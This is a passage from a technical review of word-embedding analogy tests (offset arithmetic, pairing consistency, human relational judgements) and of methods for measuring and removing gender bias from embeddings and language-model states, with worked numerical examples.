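The second expression is the first with its sign changed, so both sums miss by the same distance. The difference in accuracy must come mostly from the other words near each target. If the target has no close neighbours, it can still be the nearest word to the sum, but in a crowded region some other word will be closer. Linzen's results fit this explanation. Across the 14 categories, the change in accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change for the nearest-neighbour control, which doesn't use the offset.

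*Chicago* is in only one state, but Illinois has many cities, and the reversed test accepts only one of them. The offsets from these cities to *Illinois* also can't be exactly equal, because two cities with the same offset would need identical vectors.

### A right answer from unrelated offsets

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score of an answer into three parts. Write o₁ = b − a for the example's offset and o₂ = d − c for the offset of the pair being tested. Leaving aside the division by vector lengths, the score of d is

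(c + o₁)·d = c·d + o₁·d = c·d + o₁·o₂ + o₁·c

The last step replaces d with c + o₂. The term c·d measures the similarity within the tested pair, and o₁·o₂ measures the similarity between the offsets. The term o₁·c is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one scores highest.

Suppose the question is *apple : apples :: car : ?* and the vectors are

- *apple* (0, 0, 4, 3) and *apples* (0, 0, 3, 4)
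- *car* (4, 3, 0, 0) and *cars* (3, 4, 0, 0)
- *truck* (5, 0, 0, 0) and *pears* (0, 0, 0, 5)

The offset from *apple* to *apples* is (0, 0, −1, 1), and the offset from *car* to *cars* is (−1, 1, 0, 0). They are at right angles, so they have nothing in common. All six vectors have length 5, which means that dividing by the lengths wouldn't change the ranking:

| candidate d | c·d | o₁·o₂ | o₁·c | total |
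|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| cars | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| truck | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| pears | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Once we exclude *car*, the program correctly answers *cars*, but only because *cars* is similar to *car*. It would give the same answer with no offset or with the offset flipped. *Pears* is the only candidate with a positive offset term, and it comes last.

Real embeddings are less extreme. Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for the 40 relations in BATS, using a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. The offset term was positive on average for every relation, but almost always smaller than the similarity within the tested pair.

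### The sixty-degree rule

The same algebra explains why c wins when it is allowed as an answer. The correct word d beats c only if

(c + o₁)·(d − c) = c·o₂ + o₁·o₂ > 0

If all word vectors have length 1, c·o₂ equals cos(c, d) − 1, which is never positive. As Fournier and colleagues put it, the similarity of the offsets has to make up for the distance between c and d.

We can express this condition as an angle. For vectors of length 1, cos(c, d) − 1 equals −½|o₂|². If both offsets have length L and the angle between them is θ, the condition becomes L² cos θ > ½L², or cos θ > ½. The offsets must therefore be less than 60° apart. Their length cancels out, so short offsets can't explain why c wins, contrary to what Rogers and colleagues suggested. Fournier and colleagues also found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors.

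Most real offsets don't meet this condition. For inflections, such as plurals and past tenses, the average cosine between two offsets was 0.295, which corresponds to an angle of 73°. When Fournier and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, accuracy on inflections fell from 68.6% to 9.9%.

On encyclopedic relations, such as capitals and the colours of things, accuracy rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.3%, probably because excluding the input words sometimes excludes the right answer. In an example from Rogers and colleagues, the answer to *snow : white :: sugar : ?* is *white*, which the standard rule can never return.

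### Nine wrong answers for *remarry*

If the offsets for a relation were all the same, it wouldn't matter which example pair we used. Rogers and colleagues tried ten pairs, such as *tell : retell*, to get from *marry* to *remarry*. Only *apply : reapply* worked. The others gave *marries*, *marrying*, *eloped*, *betrothed* or *fiancée*.

The margins were small, and a higher cosine for *remarry* didn't always produce the right answer. With *apply : reapply*, *remarry* ranked first with a cosine of 0.53. With *invest : reinvest*, its cosine rose to 0.57, but *marries* ranked above it at 0.59.

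A wrong answer doesn't show that the embedding lacks the relation either, because the relation can be in the vectors even if adding one offset doesn't recover it. On BATS, LRCos, which learns from many example pairs, was much more accurate than 3CosAdd, and it did just as well when the input words were allowed as answers.

### Capitals with the wrong countries

A more direct approach measures the angles between offsets without searching for a word. Fournier and colleagues define the offset concentration of a relation as the average cosine between the offsets of its word pairs. The cosine doesn't depend on the offsets' lengths, so this measure tests whether the pairs form parallel lines, which *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) describes as a weaker claim than that they form parallelograms.

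But offsets can point the same way even if the embedding contains no information about which words belong together. Here are two invented embeddings:

| | embedding A | embedding B |
|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| China | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Paris | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Beijing | (3, −1, 0) | (3, 0, −1) |
| cosine of *France–Paris* and *China–Beijing* | 1 | 0.64 |
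| cosine of *France–Beijing* and *China–Paris* | 0.38 | 0.64 |

In both embeddings, the capitals lie in a different region from the countries, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. In embedding B, the offsets for mismatched pairs are exactly as parallel as those for correct pairs. Embedding B separates capitals from countries, but we can't use it to tell which capital belongs to France.

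Pairing consistency measures this difference. Fournier and colleagues keep the first word of each pair and shuffle the second words so that no true pairs remain. The score is the probability that the cosine between two randomly chosen true offsets is higher than the cosine between two randomly chosen shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Embedding A would score 1 and embedding B would score 0.5.

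These are the results for the Google News embedding, averaged over the relations in each part of BATS:

| | inflection | derivation | encyclopedic | lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concentration, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| concentration, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| concentration, mismatched categories | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| pairing consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

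For the third row, they paired the first words of one relation with the second words of another relation of the same type, which might match countries with animal sounds. For encyclopedic relations, the offsets of these meaningless pairs were more concentrated (0.260) than those of the real pairs (0.198). Concentration alone therefore doesn't show that an embedding encodes a relation. Pairing consistency was about 0.5 for all the artificial sets, as it should be.

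Encyclopedic relations may also have concentrated offsets because many pairs share an answer, as when several countries are each paired with "Spanish" as their language. If every pair ended in the same word, and all the word vectors were at right angles to one another, any two offsets would have a cosine of 0.5.

### What survives the controls

The consistency scores show that the standard test is flawed, but also that some of the regularities are real. Inflections have a direction that clusters of similar words can't explain. Derivations, such as *home* to *homeless*, do too, to a lesser extent. The evidence for encyclopedic relations is much weaker, but each score is an average over several relations, so the encyclopedic score of 0.559 could include one that the embedding encodes well.

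*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) points out that the offsets between word pairs with the same relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel. They are more parallel than expected by chance, but far from forming the parallelograms shown in most illustrations.

Lexicographic relations, such as synonyms and opposites, had the lowest scores, and for some of them this is unavoidable. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, note that a single offset for "opposite" would require

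*possible* − *impossible* = *impossible* − *possible*

which is true only if the two words have the same vector. We could get around this for *possible* and *impossible* by always going from the plain word to the negated one. But *sofa* and *couch* are synonyms in both directions, and neither is the natural starting point.

Measuring pairing consistency instead of accuracy also changes which results look best. The Google News embedding had higher accuracy on encyclopedic questions (19.8%) than on derivation questions (15.8%), but its pairing consistency was higher for derivation. Numberbatch, an embedding that also draws on a database of general knowledge, had an accuracy of only 36.0% on the inflection questions, but its pairing consistency was 0.924.

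The test's problems also matter for theories of analogy, because a theory that explains high accuracy may explain little more than which words are neighbours. Fournier and Dunbar tested the paraphrase theory from the previous section, which says that *king* and *woman* together predict similar contexts to *queen* and *man* together. In a sample of Wikipedia, only 16% of the relevant word pairs ever occurred within the same five-word window, yet an embedding trained on that text did about as well on analogies as expected. Where a comparison was possible, they ranked about 100 million word pairs by how well each pair paraphrased the first one, such as *king* and *woman*. For nearly every relation, the average rank of the pair that the theory predicts, such as *queen* and *man*, was in the millions. The attribute model avoids this difficulty because it uses each word's own contexts and doesn't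 need *king* and *woman* to occur together.

### Nurses, mothers and tadpoles

Comparing offsets agrees with how people compare relations for only some kinds of relation. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, people rated how similar the relations in two word pairs were, from 1 to 7. The cosine between the pairs' offsets matched their ratings best for pairs such as *farmer : tractor*, and not at all for synonyms and opposites.

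Some ratings also depended on the order of the pairs. A distance between offsets can't reproduce this, because it is the same in both directions. When people saw *angry : smile* before *exhausted : run*, they gave an average rating of 4.76, perhaps because angry people don't want to smile and exhausted people don't want to run. In the opposite order, the average rating was 2.36, perhaps because running makes people exhausted but smiling doesn't make them angry. Order made a statistically significant difference in 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25.

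People's judgements also break the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third point can't be very far from each other. *Nurse : patient* is a good match for *mother : baby*, and *mother : baby* is a good match for *frog : tadpole*, but *nurse : patient* is a bad match for *frog : tadpole*. Across twelve sets of pairs chosen to have this pattern, people rated the two good matches 5.44 and 5.43 on average, and the bad match 2.99.

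Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited*, worked out how low the third rating could be without breaking the rule. They rescaled the ratings to similarities s between 0 and 1 and used a standard psychological law, s = e^(−d), to relate similarity to distance. Distances that add up then become similarities that multiply, so the rule requires

s(first, third) ≥ s(first, second) · s(second, third)

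The average ratings become 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33. The third similarity is too low, because the rule requires at least 0.74 × 0.74, or 0.55. Eleven of the twelve sets broke the rule, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. The calculation depends on the law that converts similarity to distance, but the drop from about 5.4 to 3.0 is large.

The likely reason is that *mother : baby* contains two relations, caring for someone and being their parent, and people use whichever one fits the other pair. A static embedding has only one offset for *mother : baby*. Peterson and colleagues do not rule out a parallelogram model that uses vectors that change with context.

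Similarity to c predicted the answers that people come up with on their own only modestly better than the parallelogram did. Where the two methods ranked an answer differently, similarity to c ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. Similarity to c didn't explain why the raters in Liu and colleagues' study preferred some answers to others, but even fit to the parallelogram correlated below 0.2 with their ratings. The correlation rose only to 0.24 after Liu and colleagues trained a transformation of GloVe to make its parallelograms more exact.

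### Finding the right part of the vector

Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the internal states of four open language models. Fit to the parallelogram predicted human ratings much less well in these models than in GloVe, with standardised effects of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19.

One reason may be that an internal state contains much besides the word's meaning, such as its spelling. Feucht and colleagues tried to filter this out in Llama-2-7b. They used 80 attention heads that earlier work had identified as copying the meanings of words, and combined the heads' weights into one matrix. Applying this matrix to the internal states raised accuracy on analogies from 47% to 80%. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself did after seeing five examples. A matrix built from heads that copy exact words was better for analogies that depend on spelling, such as

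*coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*

The researchers did not choose the heads for their performance on analogies, which makes the improvement more convincing. They also appear to have allowed the input words as answers, since many of the errors were input words. But the program chose only among the words in each task, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. Measuring pairing consistency would show whether the matrix makes true pairs more parallel or mainly separates countries from capitals.

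In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) applied controls like Linzen's to analogies written as prompts, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They discarded a question if the model still gave the right answer (here, George Orwell) after they removed the second item of the first pair (Jane Austen) or the whole pair. They also checked that the model knew the relevant facts, so that a wrong answer would mean it had failed to use the analogy.

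Even so, the models' success depended on the example, as it did for *remarry*. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in a failed question with one from a successful question about the same relation, the models corrected up to 38.4% of their answers. For the remaining failures, they copied the model's internal state at the second word, here *Austen*, to the word *as*. This corrected up to another 38.1%, although they chose the layers that gave the largest improvement. In some of these failures, the model had apparently identified the relation but not applied it to the new word.

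## Gender as a test of analogies and axes

The best-known evidence of bias in word embeddings is the analogy *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to *homemaker*. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues reported it in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They also built a gender axis and tried to remove stereotypes from an embedding by deleting that axis. Other researchers have since re-examined both the analogies and the axis.

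### Ten pairs, one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News and scaled every vector to length 1. The obvious gender axis is *she* − *he*, but any single pair has its quirks. *Man* is also a verb, as in *man the station*, and *to grandfather* someone is to exempt them from a new rule. They therefore took the differences d between the words in ten pairs, such as *she–he*, *woman–man* and *Mary–John*, and used PCA to find the direction g of length 1 that maximises

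sum over pairs of (d·g)²

Their formula subtracts the midpoint of each pair. Ordinary PCA would first subtract the average difference, which would remove what the pairs have in common. With the midpoints subtracted instead, a single direction explained most of the variance in the ten differences.

A word's gender score is its projection, w·g. On the simpler *she* − *he* axis, the most female occupations included *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and the most male ones *maestro*, *skipper* and *philosopher*. The scores correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

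For most occupations, gender is only a small part of the vector. Across 327 occupations, the absolute cosine with g averaged 0.08, compared with about 0.046 for two random directions in 300 dimensions.

To find analogies, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for pairs of words x and y whose difference is parallel to *she* − *he*:

score(x, y) = cos(*she* − *he*, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

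The limit on |x − y| keeps the search from pairing unrelated words. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five workers judged the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as *queen–king*, and stereotyped in 29, such as *sewing–carpentry*.

### Taking gender out of *nurse*

The removal has two steps. The first, neutralising, subtracts a word's projection onto g and scales the result back to length 1:

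w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|

Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *king*. They listed 218 such words and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries.

The second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as *she* and *he* so that they differ only along g and lie equally far from the middle. Suppose g is (1, 0), with the female end positive:

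| | original | after neutralising | after equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| she | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.71, 0.7) |
| he | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.71, 0.7) |
| cosine of *nurse* and *she* | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| cosine of *nurse* and *he* | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Neutralising alone makes *nurse* more similar to *he* than to *she*, because *he* has the larger second coordinate. Equalising makes the two similarities the same.

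After both steps, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed. The answer to *he : doctor :: she : X* changed from *nurse* to *physician*.

### Why the answer is never *doctor*

*Physician* looks like an improvement, but the program could not have answered *doctor*, because the usual code excludes the words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that this matters for *man : doctor :: woman : X*, where the unbiased answer is arguably *doctor*. They changed the code to allow the input words and ran 3CosAdd on the Google News embedding:

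| question | input words barred | input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : X | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer |

Allowing the input words as answers also lowered the accuracy of 3CosAdd on the Google test set from 0.74 to 0.21, and that of 3CosMul from 0.75 to 0.47. The program then also completes *man : king :: woman : X* with *king*.

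If a program completes "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with *doctor*, that is weak evidence that the embedding is unbiased. The sum *doctor* − *man* + *woman* is as far from *doctor* as *woman* is from *man*, which is not very far. Suppose the step from *man* to *woman* is (1, 0) and the step from *doctor* to *nurse* is (0.5, 1), so *nurse* is clearly the more female word. The sum is then 1 away from *doctor* and 1.12 away from *nurse*, so the program returns *doctor* despite the bias. Linzen found that when the code can return words from the question, it usually returns the third one, which here is *woman*. It returns *doctor* instead because the sum is as far from *woman* as *doctor* is from *man*, and *doctor* is farther from *man* than *woman* is.

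### Choosing the vocabulary and the results

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated their pairs from the 50,000 most frequent entries. *Gynecologist* ranks 51,839th and *computer programmer* 57,255th, so neither could appear. (The analogy in their title came from 3CosAdd instead.) Nissim and colleagues used the pair-scoring formula to answer *man : doctor :: woman : X* with different vocabularies and different limits on |x − y|:

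| entries kept | limit 0.8 | limit 1.0 | limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| all | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The original settings, 50,000 entries and a limit of 1.0, give *midwife*. Other reasonable settings give answers that look more biased or less biased, and there is no known correct answer to help choose between them.

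Even *gynecologist* is hard to interpret. The top ten answers from 3CosAdd also include *obstetrician*, and in the same embedding *man* is to *doctor* as *dog* is to *veterinarian*, so the program may be matching doctors to their patients rather than people to their jobs.

Researchers can also find apparent bias by picking out answers that suggest it. In 2019, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Nissim and colleagues discovered that Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the question, which the team confirmed. The program had completed *caucasian : criminal :: black : X* with *police*. Manzini's team had searched the top answers for one that suggested bias, and found one even with the question reversed.

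They corrected the mistake in two later versions of the paper, with different examples. In the second version, three of the six reported answers ranked between second and tenth. In the third, Nissim and colleagues could not find four of the six reported answers in the top ten with any of the three formulas they tried. With 3CosAdd, one of these answers ranked about 7,000th on average. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a lower-ranked answer also report the ones above it.

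Nissim and colleagues say that the human biases in embeddings are real and need attention, but that analogies are probably the wrong tool for measuring them.

### Removing the axis but not the stereotype

The axis avoids some of these problems because every word gets a score and nobody has to choose which answer to report. But it might capture only part of what the embedding encodes about gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that gender can also link two neutral words. On an axis from *football* to *softball*, *receptionist* and *waitress* were among the five occupations closest to *softball*. After the researchers removed the gender component, *infielder* and *major leaguer* replaced those two words, though *bookkeeper* remained among the five. They called such links indirect bias and said it was hard to measure how much remained.

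In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured it in the Google News embedding after the removal and in a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in its last coordinate, which users can drop. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by their scores on *he* − *she* in the original embedding.

In one test, they used k-means to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters. In another, they trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. They also checked whether a word's original gender score still predicted how many of its nearest neighbours had the same kind of label:

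| | Google News | gender direction removed | GloVe | gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words in the right cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| correlation with neighbours' gender | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

*Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. In the two-dimensional example, *receptionist* at (0.8, 0.6) moves to (0, 1), the same place as *nurse*, and *captain* at (−0.6, −0.8) moves to (0, −1). All three now score zero for gender, but the second coordinate still separates the two female-stereotyped jobs from the male-stereotyped one.

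The formula explains why so little changes. Before rescaling, the removal changes the dot product of two neutral words from w·v to

w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

If both words have a gender score of 0.08, the average size for occupations, their similarity changes by only 0.0064. Even if both scores are 0.3, it changes by 0.09, so most words keep their neighbours.

Some of the clustering probably reflects topics that any useful embedding should separate. The extreme female words include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the extreme male ones include *rookie* and *training camp*. Gonen and Goldberg did not repeat the test with the extreme words of an unrelated direction, so it isn't clear how unusual 92.5% is. Their practical concern still applies, because a program trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men can continue to favour them by using words about male-dominated topics, even if it ignores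 the gender axis.

They conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. An axis can rank words accurately because it correlates with many other traces of the same concept. Deleting the axis leaves those traces in place, so deleting an axis that measures a concept well may not remove the concept.

This also limits what we can learn from a test by Dufter and Schütze. They found a gender axis with DensRay, removed it from every word, and compared occupations' cosines with *man* and *woman*. Before removal, *registered nurse* had a cosine of 0.12 with *man* and 0.33 with *woman*. Afterwards, *lawyer* had the largest gap in favour of *woman*, with a cosine of 0.16 with *man* and 0.27 with *woman*. The largest gaps roughly halved. However, the test checks only similarity to the two words that the axis is meant to separate. Dufter and Schütze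 present it as a qualitative example and leave a more rigorous evaluation to later work.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

Removing more directions helps. After ten rounds of the repeated removal in *Null It Out*, a new linear classifier recognised the gender association of GloVe's words 54.4% of the time. When ten hand-picked directions, such as *woman* − *man* and *mother* − *father*, were removed instead, the figure was 80.7%. People evidently can't think of all the ways an embedding encodes gender.

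After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, and k-means no longer separated the male and female clusters. But a small neural network still classified gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure to recover a concept doesn't prove that the concept is gone. Much of the bias among neighbours also remained. For professions, the correlation between the original gender score and the neighbours' gender fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

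*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear removal of gender is complete exactly when male and female words have the same average vector. In that case, any linear score w·x + b also has the same average for both groups. For the usual convex training losses, replacing each word's score with its group's average can't increase the expected loss. Since the two averages are equal, this replacement gives every word the same score, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant. If the average vectors differ, some linear classifier can do better. This explains why the single removal in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* works about as well as the repeated ones.

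*LEACE* also gives a formula for equalising the averages with the smallest possible change to the vectors. The formula whitens the vectors, removes the direction between the group averages, and reverses the whitening.

Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose the male words are at 3 and −3 on some axis and the female words at 1 and −1. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression can't use the axis to separate them. But a rule that labels a word male when it is more than 2 away from zero classifies every word correctly.

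### Gender within a profession

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. In one test, *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's vectors for short online biographies, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. The gender gap below is the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession:

| | professions correct | gender gap |
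|---|---|---|
| original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| after removal | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| after removal, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

More than half of the improvement disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier on the new vectors. A likely reason is that gender can still be detected among people with the same profession, a possibility *Null It Out* had already raised.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the concept and the task are associated. A simple case shows why. Suppose 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% are surgeons, while the men have the opposite proportions. If gender is linearly unreadable within each profession, male and female nurses have the same average vector, **n**, and male and female surgeons share another, **s**. The overall averages are

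women: 0.9**n** + 0.1**s**

men: 0.1**n** + 0.9**s**

These are equal only if **n** = **s**, in which case a linear classifier can't tell nurses from surgeons either. We can hide gender overall or within each profession, but hiding it both ways removes the linear information about professions.

He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings, not text. Across four models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the concept was still readable within groups after *LEACE* was applied. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the overall and within-group tests differed. They propose removing the differences within each group instead. This keeps more of the information needed for the task, but someone who knows that a person is a nurse can still guess that she is a woman.

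### Going beyond linear removal

Hiding gender from non-linear classifiers removes more of the other information in the vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a part of the space where the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. On GloVe, this reduced a neural network's accuracy at recognising gender from 100% to 51.8%, but it kept only 125 dimensions, and the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, keeping 150 dimensions reduced accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9% and on professions from 80.0% to 65.5%.

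Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, get a better trade-off. One network turns a vector into a code, and a second network rebuilds the vector from the code and a gender label. Because the second network gets the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain gender, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the two. The table gives approximate results for biographies, using internal states from four language models:

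| | gender recognised | professions correct |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% |

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, the code contains no information about gender and loses nothing else. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of all the other information in the vector. The biographies violate this assumption because some professions have many more women than others. A code that identifies nurses must reveal something about gender, so the gender classifiers may not have found everything that was left. Simai and colleagues warn that removing a concept does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection.

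### One gender direction in a language model

These results suggest that, as with word embeddings, removing one direction from a language model's internal states, or even all linearly readable information about gender, can leave gender information behind. Researchers still often use a single direction. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) adapts the 2016 method by subtracting a model's internal state for "She is" from its state for "He is", doing the same for other pairs, and taking the first principal component of the differences. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) assumes that a model may encode gender along one dimension, but acknowledges that some notions of gender have several.

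Adding a single direction may be enough to change a model's answers, even if the concept is also encoded elsewhere. Removing a concept is harder because the model may still use any trace that remains. The same problem arises when researchers remove individual neurons instead of directions. *GKnow* (2026) switched off up to 50 neurons in a Llama model that were linked to gender stereotypes but not to factual gender. This shifted some of the model's probabilities by a statistically significant amount, but not enough to change its predictions.
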